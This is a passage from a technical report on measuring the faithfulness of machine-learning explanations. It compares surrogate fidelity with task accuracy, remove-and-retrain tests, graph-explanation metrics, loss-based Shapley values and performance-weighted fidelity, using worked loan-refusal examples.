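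Zhou calls accuracy useless when the goal is to understand the network, but then calls it undesirable for the rules to be more accurate than the network, because such rules cannot show how the network works. If so, accuracy is useful as a warning sign. For a given model and fidelity, each extra point of accuracy means the surrogate hides more of the model's errors. An auditor should check a surrogate's accuracy without rewarding it, or better still, compute fidelity on the model's errors directly.

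Bewley's *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box Agent?* (2020) applies Zhou's argument to modern explanation research and puts this point more strongly. Bewley argues that if the purpose is to understand a model that will stay in use, a surrogate that outperforms it is an "actively bad result" because it may obscure the model's limitations. Bewley also sees no coherent position between the two goals.

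Yang and colleagues' weighted sum is such a halfway position. With equal weights, it selected the surrogate that conceals the postcode rule. Under Zhou's division, this happened because the evaluator never decided whether the lender would keep the model.

An organisation with both goals can extract a separate set of rules for each. A bank, for example, may need to explain last year's refusals and also want a simpler model for next year. A single compromise would probably serve both purposes badly, because the refused applicants need an account of the old model's mistakes, which the rules for next year's applicants should not repeat.

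Later researchers have adopted the division but have not always accepted its consequences. Ramon and colleagues distinguish the same two purposes and judge their rules mainly by fidelity, because they want to explain a classifier. Bonasera and Carrizosa (2024), in *A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles*, found that papers on extracting rules from tree ensembles (models that combine many decision trees) compared methods by predictive performance and neglected fidelity. They designed their own method to retain most of the ensemble's predictive power and represent its structure faithfully, and they report results for both, which does no harm as long as nobody adds the two together.

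Bonasera and Carrizosa also distinguish external fidelity, whether the surrogate's outputs agree with the model's, from internal fidelity, whether the surrogate reaches its outputs in the same way as the model. One test of internal fidelity compares how the surrogate and the model rank the input features by importance. Even surrogate A, which copies all 200 of the model's errors, may do so for different reasons than the model. If most people in certain postcodes share a first language, a rule based on language could reproduce most of the refusals that a postcode rule causes. A lender relying on that surrogate would then remove language from its model instead of postcode.

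### Agents that act on their surroundings

Zhou wrote about models that classify separate cases. Bewley extended his argument to agents, which are programs that choose a sequence of actions, such as how hard to accelerate a car. An agent has no list of true answers to check its actions against. Its performance is usually the total reward it collects over time, such as a reward for covering distance without crashing. The nearest equivalent of a surrogate's task accuracy is therefore the reward the surrogate would collect if it controlled the car itself.

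Fidelity also becomes harder to define, because each action changes the next situation. If a surrogate brakes slightly later than the original agent, it reaches the next junction closer to the car in front and has to react to a situation that the original might never have faced. These differences build up over the journey. An evaluator could measure agreement over the situations the original agent meets, those the surrogate meets when it drives, or a selection of important ones, and each choice generally gives a different score.

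When the goal is to understand an agent that will stay in use, Bewley recommends defaulting to the situations that the agent itself meets. He questions an earlier study that trained a decision tree on the situations the tree met, then analysed the tree to prove that the original agent was stable. If the tree and the agent meet different situations, the proof may not apply to the agent.

An equal reward also doesn't show that a surrogate is faithful, just as two drivers can have the same accident record with completely different habits. Conversely, a surrogate can agree with an agent almost everywhere and still perform worse. Bewley cites a tree trained to copy a program playing a Mario game. As the tree grew, its reward levelled off about 30% below the program's, and a final doubling in size brought no improvement.

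His most striking example comes from his own earlier paper, *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning* (Bewley, Lawry and Richards, 2020). The researchers simulated 11 vehicles on each of five road layouts, all following the same controller, which chose among five levels of acceleration at every step. They recorded its choices, fitted a very large decision tree to 125,000 of them, and pruned the tree step by step into smaller versions. They then used several of these smaller trees to control the vehicles.

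According to Bewley, the medium-sized trees were around twice as effective at avoiding crashes as the largest ones, although the largest agreed with the controller on more than 99.9% of unseen cases. A tree with 99.9% fidelity could still cause problems. In a run of 1,000 steps, 11 vehicles make 11,000 decisions, so the tree would disagree with the controller about 11 times.

The original experiment supports a more cautious reading. Bewley and colleagues tested two hand-written controllers. No tree could match one of them on more than about 97.5% of cases, so the 99.9% figure must refer to the other, which was itself a decision tree with 39 endpoints. Except for the most heavily pruned, the trees copying that controller averaged one or two failures per 100 runs. A failure was a collision or a traffic jam that stopped the vehicles. A twofold difference could therefore rest on a single failure.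 The researchers had no firm explanation for the difference, but suggested that smaller trees may change their acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

If that explanation is right, the medium-sized trees were safer because they copied the controller less exactly. That would help someone who wants a safe, readable controller, but not someone trying to work out how the original controller drives.

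### A straight-line copy of a neural network

Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, tested whether a faithful surrogate for a model that outputs a number also predicts well. According to Eshbaugh's poster, the paper was part of the 2nd Workshop on Scientific Methods for Understanding Deep Learning at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference, and not part of the main conference.

Eshbaugh compared three models on each dataset: a linear model fitted to the true values, a neural network fitted to the same values, and a linear surrogate fitted to the network's outputs. Eshbaugh measured fidelity with the linearity score, which is the R² of the surrogate against the network. A score near 0 means that a linear formula captures almost none of the variation in the network's outputs. The score describes the network rather than the data, since a network can learn a nearly linear function from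 data that are far from linear.

As a check, Eshbaugh first used artificial data that follow the curve x·sin(x), plus some noise, for x between −4 and 4. The network fitted the data with an R² of 0.98. No straight line fits this curve, and both linear models and the linearity score came out at about −0.01. So the measure gives a sensible result when the network's behaviour is clearly not linear.

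The second dataset contains medical insurance costs. The surrogate's fidelity was 0.92, but its R² against the true costs was much lower than the network's, and lower even than the plain linear model's.

| Model | R² against the true insurance costs |
|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.87 |
| Plain linear model | 0.78 |
| Linear surrogate of the network | 0.67 |

The surrogate matches the network less closely than an R² of 0.92 suggests. It leaves 8% of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained, and because variance is a squared quantity, it typically misses those outputs by √0.08, or about 28% of their standard deviation. The network typically misses the true costs by √0.13, or about 36% of their standard deviation. If the outputs and the true costs vary by similar amounts, the surrogate's errors in matching the network are nearly 80% as large as the network's own errors.

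Eshbaugh argues that the network outperforms a linear model because of behaviour that a linear surrogate cannot capture. This explains why the surrogate did worse than the network, but not why it did worse than the plain linear model, which cannot capture that behaviour either.

### Testing the insurance result

A short calculation, which is this report's own, shows where the extra loss must come from. It is exact only if both linear models are fit by least squares on the same sample used to score all three models.

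Let y stand for the true costs and h for the network's outputs, and let L(·) be the best linear fit to whatever stands in the brackets. The plain model is L(y) and the surrogate is L(h). Least-squares fits can be added and subtracted, so

L(h) = L(y) − L(y − h).

The network's error is y − h, so the surrogate equals the plain model minus the part of that error that a linear formula can predict. If the network exaggerates how steeply costs rise with age, the surrogate has the full exaggeration too, while the plain model does not because it was fitted without the network.

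What remains after a least-squares fit is uncorrelated with every linear formula in the inputs. The squared errors therefore add up:

squared error of surrogate = squared error of plain model + squared size of L(y − h).

Dividing by the total variation in the true costs turns this into a statement about R²:

R²(plain model) − R²(surrogate) = linear part of the network's error, as a share of the total variation.

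The linear part of the error cannot exceed the total error, 1 − 0.87 = 0.13, so the surrogate can fall behind the plain model by at most 0.13. The reported gap is 0.78 − 0.67 = 0.11. On this reading, about 85% of the network's squared error was a linear bias, or between 74% and 96% allowing for rounding in the published figures.

Of the surrogate's total loss of 0.20 against the network, 0.09 came from failing to follow the network's useful curves and 0.11 from copying its linear mistakes. The second part quantifies Zhou's dilemma. A surrogate of a network without such a bias would have tied with the plain model at 0.78, so the surprising part of the result depends on a flaw in this network.

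However, the flaw looks suspiciously large. If most of the network's error were linear, fitting a linear formula to the errors and adding it to the outputs would raise the network's R² from 0.87 to about 0.98. That seems implausibly high for medical costs, which depend a lot on chance.

The most likely explanation is that the figures come from held-out data, which were not used to fit the models. The slightly negative scores on the artificial data support this, because a least-squares line with an intercept cannot score below zero on the data used to fit it. The equation holds only approximately on held-out data, so some of the 0.11 may be due to differences between the fitting data and the held-out data. The insurance result is therefore good evidence that a surrogate can have high fidelity and poor accuracy, but weaker evidence about how often this happens or how large the gap usually is.

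### Housing prices outside the training range

Eshbaugh's last experiment tested whether fidelity remains informative on cases outside the training range. Eshbaugh trained the models to predict California housing prices using only the middle 80% of the income distribution, then tested them on that range and on the bottom and top 10%. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of typical error size, for the network and the surrogate.

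| Homes tested | Surrogate's fidelity | Network's error | Surrogate's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% by income | 0.651 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Top 10% | 0.675 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

Fidelity was almost the same for middle and high incomes, but the surrogate predicted much worse than the network for middle incomes and better for high ones. From the middle group to the top group, the network's typical error grew by 79% and the surrogate's by only 17%. The network had probably learned curves that fit ordinary incomes but not high ones, where a straight line was more accurate.

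At the bottom of the income range, fidelity fell to less than half its earlier value, although the network's error hardly changed. At the top, the network became far less accurate without any drop in fidelity. Anyone who monitored only the surrogate's agreement with the network would therefore have looked for problems at the bottom instead of the top.

Eshbaugh concludes from the reversal that explanations with high fidelity may give the wrong idea of which model predicts better. But the housing surrogate is a weak example of high fidelity, because its score of about 0.65 leaves a third of the variance in the network's outputs unexplained. The difference between a surrogate's typical error and its network's can never exceed the typical disagreement between the two, so a surrogate that matched the network almost perfectly at the top of the income range would have had almost the same typical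 error on those homes.

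## Scores that bring in the true label

Zhou's advice gives an evaluator two separate numbers, fidelity and task accuracy. Other researchers use the true answer to calculate the explanation score, which is the most direct way to let a model's performance guide the measurement. Some check whether the model's output is still correct after they remove part of the input. Others retrain a model without that part, or divide the model's error among the features. The model's mistakes affect each kind of score differently.

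### Explaining the phenomenon or the model

Graph neural networks take a set of connected items as input, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. An explanation of their output is usually a subgraph, meaning the few atoms and bonds that supposedly mattered most. GraphFramEx, an evaluation framework that Amara and colleagues published in 2022, distinguishes between explaining the phenomenon and explaining the model. For example, a chemist may want to know why a molecule is toxic, while a developer may want to know why the model labels it toxic.

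PyTorch Geometric's *torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity*, a documentation page for a software library, gives a pair of formulas for each purpose. Let y be the true answer and ŷ the model's output on the full input. Let ŷ(S) be its output on the explanation alone and ŷ(rest) its output on everything else. For the phenomenon, the two scores over N cases are

fid₊ = (1/N) Σ |1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(rest) = y]|,

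fid₋ = (1/N) Σ |1[ŷ = y] − 1[ŷ(S) = y]|,

and for the model they are

fid₊ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(rest) = ŷ],

fid₋ = 1 − (1/N) Σ 1[ŷ(S) = ŷ].

These resemble comprehensiveness and sufficiency, so a good explanation has a high fid₊ and a low fid₋. The characterization score combines the two as a weighted harmonic mean:

characterization = (w₊ + w₋) / (w₊/fid₊ + w₋/(1 − fid₋)).

PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* sets both weights to 0.5 by default. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two parts, so a very poor fid₊ keeps the score low even when fid₋ is excellent.

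With only two classes, the phenomenon and model versions always give the same score. Any change in the output must be from right to wrong or from wrong to right, and the absolute value counts both as 1. A user who switches between the two versions on a toxic-or-not task will get the same number, even if the model makes many mistakes.

With three classes they can differ. Suppose a lender's model sorts 100 applicants into those who will repay on time, repay late or default, and classifies 70 of them correctly. The evaluator removes the details cited in each explanation and runs the model again. The last column uses the phenomenon formula without the absolute value. The numbers are invented.

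| Effect of removing the explanation | Applicants | Model version | Phenomenon version | Signed version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right output becomes wrong | 40 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| Wrong output becomes right | 8 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong output becomes a different wrong output | 12 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Output stays the same | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fid₊ | 100 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.32 |

The model version exceeds the phenomenon version by 0.12, the share of applicants whose output changed from one wrong answer to another. This gap cannot exceed the model's error rate, so it is at most 0.05 for a model that is right 95% of the time.

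Ignoring those 12 applicants lowers fid₊, but the same omission improves fid₋. Suppose running the model on the explanations alone changes 25 outputs, 10 of them from one wrong answer to another. Then fid₋ is 0.25 in the model version and 0.15 in the phenomenon version, and the characterization scores are 0.67 and 0.61. With other numbers, the phenomenon version could have the higher characterization score. Of the phenomenon version's two fidelity scores, fid₋ is the more misleading. If the model predicts "default" on the full application and "repay late" on the explanation alone, and the applicant would have repaid on time, the explanation fails to reproduce the output but counts as a perfect success.

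The average of the signed version is the drop in accuracy, here from 70% to 38%. For a single case, the score is negative when removing the inputs cited in the explanation corrects an error. This happens with the wrongly refused applicant, whom the model approves once the evaluator replaces her postcode. Attributing the refusal to her postcode is faithful but scores −1, while attributing it to a detail that had no effect scores 0. The minus sign would help a developer looking for the causes of errors, but an evaluator who ranks explanations by this score would put the faithful one last.

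Some authors use accuracy loss as a fidelity measure anyway. In *Visual Explanations and Perturbation-Based Fidelity Metrics for Feature-Based Models*, Mozolewski, Bobek and Nalepa disturb heartbeat recordings in proportion to each explanation's importance scores and plot how the classifier's accuracy falls as the disturbance grows. They present the area under this curve as a measure of consistency with the model. Using accuracy loss instead of the share of changed outputs makes little difference there, because their classifier separates normal from abnormal heartbeats with an accuracy of 0.98. With two classes, the raw accuracy loss can differ from the share of changed outputs by at most twice the error rate, which is four percentage points for this classifier. For a model with 70% accuracy, the difference could reach 60 points.

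True labels can also appear unexpectedly in a fidelity formula. *GInX-Eval* (Amara, El-Assady and Ying, 2023) describes faithfulness as the measure for explanations that focus on the model, but its formula compares the probability of the true class on the full graph and on the explanation alone. Suppose that on the full graph a model gives probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 to two wrong classes and 0.1 to the right one, and that on the explanation alone it gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The model's answer has changed, but the formula shows no difference because the probability of the right class is still 0.1. This cannot happen with two classes, because a change in one probability always changes the other by the same amount.

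Evaluators have often graded graph explanations against patterns they built into artificial data. More recently, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) proposed tests that do not need these planted answers. It argues that a model may have learned patterns that differ from human labels, so explanations should reflect the model's behaviour rather than the labels. This returns to Jacovi and Goldberg's position.

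### Removing features and retraining

The scores so far run the original model on incomplete inputs, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a way around this called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain". It works as follows:

1. Train a model and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
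2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring 10% of pixels with the average colour. Repeat with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%.
3. At each level, train new models from scratch on the altered training images and measure their accuracy on the altered test images.

Lower accuracy counts as better because it means the attribution has identified pixels that a new model needs. Both the retraining and the accuracy measurement use the true label.

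Hooker and colleagues first checked the method on artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. They ranked the features in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones at the top. Accuracy fell quickly as they removed the useless features without retraining the model, so the worst ranking looked fairly good. When they retrained it, accuracy did not fall until all 12 were gone.

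They then tested 18 attribution methods on three image datasets, training five networks for each altered version. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, the network's normal accuracy was 76.68%. With 90% of the pixels removed at random, accuracy was 0.5% for the original network and 63.53% for retrained networks. Most of the drop in an ordinary deletion test can therefore come from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

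Three popular methods, including the plain gradient, did worse than the random ranking at every level on all three datasets. They also did no better than an edge detector that never uses the model. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better than random. Both compute attributions for many noisy copies of the image, then combine them: SmoothGrad-Squared averages their squares, and VarGrad takes their variance.

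Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is not the one the attributions describe. They argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. If accuracy does not drop, either the pixels were useless to the original model or the image contains the same information elsewhere. Similarly, a model may read only an applicant's monthly income, but a retrained model can use the annual figure once the monthly one is removed, so accuracy may not fall until both are missing.

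This argument is reasonable for two networks of the same design that were trained on the same images and perform about equally well. It is much weaker when the original model is bad. Suppose a badly trained model refuses people by postcode alone and is right 70% of the time. A new model without postcodes reaches 80% by using debts and income, while a new model without debts reaches only 72%. ROAR would rank an attribution to debts above one to postcode, although the original model never used debts. *GANMEX* (2020) points out that ROAR mostly indicates whether an explanation method finds the key features of the dataset, because it tests a series of retrained models.

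### Clues in the holes

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new model can learn from the positions of the missing pixels. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) used ROAR but warned of this.

In an extreme case, an attribution might mark the top half of an image whenever the original model outputs "cat" and the bottom half whenever it outputs "dog". After removal, a new model can recover the original output from which half is blank. Its accuracy stays about as high as the original model's, so ROAR gives the attribution a poor score, whether or not it was faithful. The new model would also repeat the original model's errors. The original model's outputs are mostly right on the training images, so the new model learns to predict the class from the blank half, which corresponds to the wrong class on any test image that the original model got wrong.

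Rong and colleagues analysed this leak in 2022 and proposed ROAD, a variant that fills the holes in a way meant to make them harder to detect. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) argue that both tests have a different flaw. In a version presented at a 2026 workshop, they prove that an attribution can get a better ROAR score after losing all its information about the model.

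Their proof uses two features, each 0 or 1 at random, and a true label that always equals the first. In a loan example, the first feature could be debts and the second postcode. The informative attribution selects debts half the time and postcode the other half, depending on which one the model relied on. The uninformative attribution always selects debts. The evaluator removes the selected feature and retrains.

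Song and colleagues state the result in terms of information, but it converts easily to accuracy. Under the uninformative attribution, debts are always missing, so the new model can only guess and is right 50% of the time. Under the informative one, debts remain in half the cases, and the best possible model is right 75% of the time. Lower is better, so the informative attribution scores worse, precisely because it shows when the model relied on a worthless feature. The example is tiny and artificial, but it matches the situation in which Yang and colleagues wanted better measurement.

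Song and colleagues then looked for a similar effect in real images. They blurred attributions with two standard filters, which cannot add information about the model because they use neither the image nor the model. ROAR scores improved in 76 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 74 with the other. ROAD scores improved in 78 and 76, respectively. These counts don't measure the size of the changes, some of which were small.

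The likely cause is the shape of the removed area. In a test on a dataset of bird photographs, half of each image was removed, either as scattered random pixels or as one random rectangle. Accuracy after retraining was 71% with scattered pixels and 28% with the rectangle, although neither choice depended on a model. A network can largely reconstruct a bird from scattered pixels but not from an image with a large hole. Across attribution methods without blurring, a simple measure of how patchy the attribution was accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share of pixels removed.

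This raises doubts about ROAR's best-known finding, that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad have an advantage over the other methods. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image. Part of the two methods' advantage may therefore come from the shape of what they remove, but it is hard to say how much, since whole objects also contain much of the information that identifies them.

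### The version for graphs

GInX-Eval adapts the procedure to graph neural networks. Amara and colleagues remove the top-ranked edges (the connections between items) in steps of 10%. At each step they fine-tune the original network, meaning they continue its training on the reduced graphs, where ROAR would start again from scratch. Their score is

GInX(t) = 1 − test accuracy after removing the top fraction t of edges.

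A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

EdgeRank = Σₜ (1 − t) × (GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t)), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8.

Suppose removing edges lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points. EdgeRank is 0.3 if the whole drop comes in the first step, and 0.15 if it comes when the share of edges removed goes from 50% to 60%.

A less accurate model starts with an advantage on GInX. Before the evaluator removes anything, GInX equals the model's error rate, so it is 0.4 for a model with 60% accuracy and 0.05 for one with 95%. GInX scores should therefore not be used to compare explanations of different models. EdgeRank does not have this problem because it uses only the changes in GInX.

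Amara and colleagues tested 12 explanation methods on six datasets, including molecules and artificial graphs with planted patterns. They added three reference rankings of the edges: the correct ranking according to the dataset's creators, its reverse, and a random ranking. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they removed the useless edges first. With fine-tuning, removing those edges first did not lower accuracy, and on the artificial graphs they used as a check, accuracy fell sharply after they removed only the top 10% of edges in the correct ranking.

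Under GInX-Eval, gradient-based methods and occlusion mostly scored worst, and several methods did no better than random, while the well-known GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer did well. This contradicted earlier studies using ordinary faithfulness scores, in which gradient-based methods and occlusion had beaten GNNExplainer and PGMExplainer.

But on every dataset with known correct edges except one, removing random edges damaged accuracy about as much as removing the correct ones. Amara and colleagues attribute this to correlations between edges, since losing a few informative edges may be enough to spoil a pattern. If so, failing to beat the random ranking is only weak evidence against an explanation method, because the correct explanation often fails to beat it too.

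They also use the score to check whether the correct edges in published datasets are informative to the network. Fine-tuning on true labels makes this check doubtful when the network is wrong. If the network had been relying on the wrong edges, fine-tuning could teach it to use the correct ones, which would then score as informative.

### Dividing up the loss

An attribution can also take the true answer into account by dividing the loss, rather than the model's output, among the features. The loss measures how bad a prediction was. A common choice is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer. SAGE, which Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, computes Shapley values of the loss and averages them over a dataset. A feature gets a high value if it improves the model's predictions and a negative value if it makes them worse.

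In the earlier example, the model refuses an applicant who would have repaid. Her postcode adds 2 to the log-odds of default (the logarithm of the odds the model gives to default), and her income subtracts 1. Without either feature, the log-odds are 0, a default probability of one half.

| Features the model uses | Log-odds of default | Probability of repayment | Negative log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
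| Neither | 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 |
| Postcode | 2 | 0.12 | −2.13 |
| Income | −1 | 0.73 | −0.31 |
| Both | 1 | 0.27 | −1.31 |

The postcode changes the last column by −1.43 when added first and by −1.00 when added after income, so its Shapley value is the average, about −1.22. The two changes for income are +0.38 and +0.81, so its value is about +0.60. The postcode, which the model relied on most, made the prediction worse, and income partly offset this.

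If the same applicant would have defaulted, the loss-based values would be about +0.78 for postcode and −0.40 for income. An attribution of the output would be +2 and −1 whether or not the applicant would have defaulted, because the model's output is the same. The sign of a loss-based value shows whether the feature helped on this case, and its size depends on how much the model used the feature and how right the model was.

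Averaging can hide a feature's effect on the model's outputs. Suppose the model treats 100 applicants in this way and 61 of them default. The gains from the defaulters and the losses from the others nearly cancel, so both features average about zero. This result shows that using postcodes in this way did not improve the predictions, which a developer deciding whether to keep the feature would want to know. Someone might misread it as showing that the model ignores postcodes, although the postcode moved each of the 100 outputs by 2.

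Loss can also be used to evaluate explanations that consist of training examples. In one test, described in the German research centre DFKI's catalogue of evaluation methods, Guo and colleagues removed the training examples that an explanation identified as influential, retrained the model and measured the change in loss on the case being explained. Removing helpful examples should increase the loss, and removing misleading ones should reduce it. In both cases, a larger change counts as better. This avoids the problem with the signed accuracy score, because an explanation that correctly identifies the examples behind an error scores well.

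### One refusal under five scores

The table applies all the scores to the same explanation to make their differences easier to see. The attribution faithfully names the applicant's postcode, and removing the postcode changes her wrongful refusal to an approval.

| Score | What it measures | Result for the faithful attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Model version of fid₊ | Whether the output depends on the named feature | 1, the best possible |
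| Phenomenon version of fid₊ | Whether the output's correctness depends on it | 1, the best possible |
| Signed version | Whether the feature makes the output correct | −1, the worst possible |
| ROAR or GInX-Eval | Whether new or further training can do without the feature | Poor if postcodes predict repayment badly |
| Loss-based Shapley value | How much the feature improved the prediction | Negative for postcode |

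Unlike the others, the last row is not a grade for an explanation. A negative value for postcode is correct and is not a sign of a bad attribution.

A high ROAR score is the weakest evidence of how the model reasons. An economist could list the usual predictors of default without running the lender's model, and the list might score very well because any new model would predict less accurately without them. The phenomenon version of fid₊ is better in this respect because it depends on how the original model behaves. A high loss-based value is evidence that the model uses a feature and that this improves its predictions, but the model may still rely more heavily on another feature that helps in some cases and harms in others.

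### True to the model or true to the data

Using the true label is one way to connect an explanation to the world. There is a related dispute about attributions that do not use the label. To compute a Shapley value, one has to run the model with some features missing and fill in values for them. One can draw these values from the whole dataset, regardless of the remaining features, or draw only values that usually occur with those features.

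The choice matters when features are correlated. Suppose a model's log-odds of default are twice the applicant's postcode score and depend on nothing else. The postcode score has a correlation of 0.8 with a score for the applicant's first language, and both scores have an average of 0 and the same spread. This applicant scores 1 on both. With the first option, postcode gets 2 and language gets 0. With the second, her language score alone gives an expected postcode score of 0.8, and so expected log-odds of 1.6. Language therefore adds 1.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes after postcode, which averages to 0.8. Postcode gets the remaining 1.2.

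Critics of the first option say it runs the model on combinations of postcode and language that hardly exist. Critics of the second say it credits language, which the model never reads. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Hugh Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee argued that neither option is right in general. An applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision needs an attribution that is true to the model. A biologist who uses a model to find genes related to a drug's effect may prefer one that is true to the data, because a gene can matter even if the model relied on a correlated one instead.

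This seems right, but being true to the data in this sense does not make an explanation more correct about the outcome, because it reflects how the inputs are related, not whether the model's answer was right. An attribution that splits a wrongful refusal between postcode and language describes the same error in a different way. Someone investigating discrimination might well want to see it, but an engineer repairing the model would waste time looking for a language feature that the model doesn't have.

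ROAR tests fidelity to the data more than to the original model, because retraining lets a new model use the remaining correlations. If first language can substitute for postcode, removing postcodes would hardly change accuracy. The attribution to postcode would then score poorly, even though postcode was the only feature the original model used.

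## Weighting fidelity by how well the model performs

Performance-weighted fidelity uses the true label only to decide how much each case counts. It keeps an ordinary fidelity test, such as whether a surrogate copies the model's output, and gives more weight to cases where the target model does well, or to models that perform well. This comes closest to what Yang and colleagues asked for.

Ordinary fidelity can be almost unaffected by a model's performance. *How Good is your Explanation?* (2020) compared normally trained image classifiers with versions with progressively randomized parameters and versions trained on switched labels. The fidelity of the tested explanation methods barely changed, even for very bad classifiers. The paper considers this appropriate for a fidelity score, but concludes that fidelity is only a first step towards a good explanation.

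Topic searches of preprints found no paper that directly answers Yang and colleagues, but the searches did not trace every work that cites them. Researchers have published two related practices: scoring only the cases a model gets right, and choosing models on accuracy and explanation quality together. This report introduces two other methods for analysis, weighting each case by the probability that the model is right and multiplying fidelity by accuracy.

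### Weights applied to surrogates A and B

Surrogates A and B from the earlier example both have a fidelity of 0.90 to a model that is right on 80% of cases, but A copies all of the model's errors and B only half. If w is the share of the total weight that falls on cases the model gets right, then

weighted fidelity = w × (fidelity on correct cases) + (1 − w) × (fidelity on errors).

| Rule for counting cases | w | Surrogate A | Surrogate B |
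|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore errors | 1 | 0.875 | 1.00 |
| Count each error as half a case | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Count every case equally | 0.8 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Give errors and correct cases equal total weight | 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Count only errors | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

B scores higher than A when w is above 0.8 and lower when it is below. This threshold equals the model's accuracy because the two surrogates tie when every case counts equally, and correct cases then hold 80% of the weight. Any discount on errors therefore favours B, which fails to reproduce half of them.

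A modest discount on the model's errors can also reverse a lead in ordinary fidelity. Suppose A copied 720 of the model's 800 correct outputs instead of 700. Its ordinary fidelity would rise to 0.92, against 0.90 for B. If each error counted as 0.8 of a correct case, the two would tie again, and any larger discount would put B ahead.

### Leaving the errors out

*Soft-CAM* (2025), which describes a way to build heatmaps into medical image classifiers, tests fidelity only on images the classifier got right. The researchers divide each heatmap into patches of 33 by 33 pixels and cover the patches in order of importance. After each step, they record the relative drop in the classifier's confidence in its predicted class. They use the true label only to select the images. Because these heatmaps are part of the classifier, they are not post-hoc explanations, but anyone testing post-hoc heatmaps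 could select images the same way.

The selection is harmless if readers know that the score describes only correct outputs. But a doctor looking at a new scan doesn't know whether the classifier got it right, so she can't tell whether the score applies to the heatmap she sees.

Comparisons between models also become harder to interpret. If one classifier is right on 95% of images and another on 60%, the evaluator tests their explanations on different sets of images, and the weaker classifier's set probably contains mostly easy ones. Its explanations could score well because the evaluator tested them on few difficult images.

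### Weighting by the chance of being right

A less drastic scheme would keep every case and weight it by the estimated probability pᵢ that the model is right about it:

weighted fidelity = Σᵢ pᵢ · 1[g(xᵢ) = h(xᵢ)] / Σᵢ pᵢ.

Weighting fidelity by an estimate of how well the model performs on a case doesn't require the true label for that case, so an evaluator could apply it to a model already in use. The estimate might come from the model's own confidence or from a second model trained to predict its mistakes.

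Suppose the estimates are calibrated, which means that the model is right on 70% of the cases with an estimate of 0.7, and so on. A case with estimate p carries weight p and is right with probability p, so it adds p² on average to the weight on correct cases. The average of p is the model's accuracy a, and in a large sample

w = E[p²] / E[p] = a + Var(p) / a.

If every estimate is 0.8, the variance is zero, w is 0.8, and surrogates A and B tie. If half the estimates are 0.95 and half are 0.65, w rises to only 0.83, and A scores 0.896 while B scores 0.914. These scores assume that a surrogate's rate of agreement depends on whether the model is right, but not also on the model's confidence.

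With two possible answers, a calibrated model that picks the likelier one has at least a 0.5 probability of being right. If its accuracy is 0.8, its estimates vary most when 60% are 1 and 40% are 0.5. Even then, w is only 0.875, and the scores are 0.89 for A and 0.94 for B. Calibrated weights therefore discount errors much less than Soft-CAM's selection does, because most of the wrong answers had seemed likely to be right beforehand.

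Uncalibrated estimates cause a worse problem. If a model reports 0.95 confidence on every case, every case gets the same weight and the measure reduces to ordinary fidelity. In the earlier loan example, the wrongly refused applicant had a refusal score of 20, equivalent to a refusal probability of 1, so her case would keep its full weight, while a correct but less confident refusal would lose some. If a model is generally more confident about its errors than about its correct outputs, the scheme gives explanations more credit for copying the errors than for copying the correct outputs.

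An evaluator can check the estimates only against known outcomes, and a lender usually learns the outcome only for people it approves. The only errors in its records are approvals that ended in default, so a second model trained on those records would have no examples of wrongful refusals, the mistake made in her case. Scoring only known correct cases has the same gap, because it would test explanations of good approvals but not refusals.

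### Multiplying by accuracy

Multiplying fidelity by the model's overall accuracy is simpler but doesn't change the ranking of explanations of the same model. Surrogates A and B, for example, stay tied at 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Multiplying accuracy by fidelity makes the two interchangeable when comparing models. A model with 95% accuracy and an explanation with a fidelity of 0.80 scores 0.76, the same as a model with 80% accuracy and an explanation with a fidelity of 0.95, even though an auditor would learn very different things from the two explanations.

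Suppose each model's explanation is a surrogate tested on 1,000 cases. The more accurate model makes 50 errors, and its surrogate disagrees with it on 200 cases. Those cases could include all 50 errors, so the surrogate might reproduce none of them. The less accurate model makes 200 errors, but its surrogate disagrees with it on only 50 cases, so it must reproduce at least 150 of the errors. Multiplying accuracy by fidelity gives both surrogates the same score despite this difference.

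*Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanation features, describes accuracy and fidelity as related but distinct. A more informative combination would be the share of all cases in which the model is right and the surrogate copies it. That share is 0.70 for A and 0.80 for B, so it at least distinguishes them, though it too gives no credit for copied errors.

### Choosing a model and its explanations together

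Adding the two numbers lets the evaluator decide how much each matters. *When Explainability Meets Privacy* (2025) does this for language-processing models trained with differential privacy, a technique that limits what a model reveals about any one person in its training data. Its composite score is

CS = α·F1 + (1 − α)·E,

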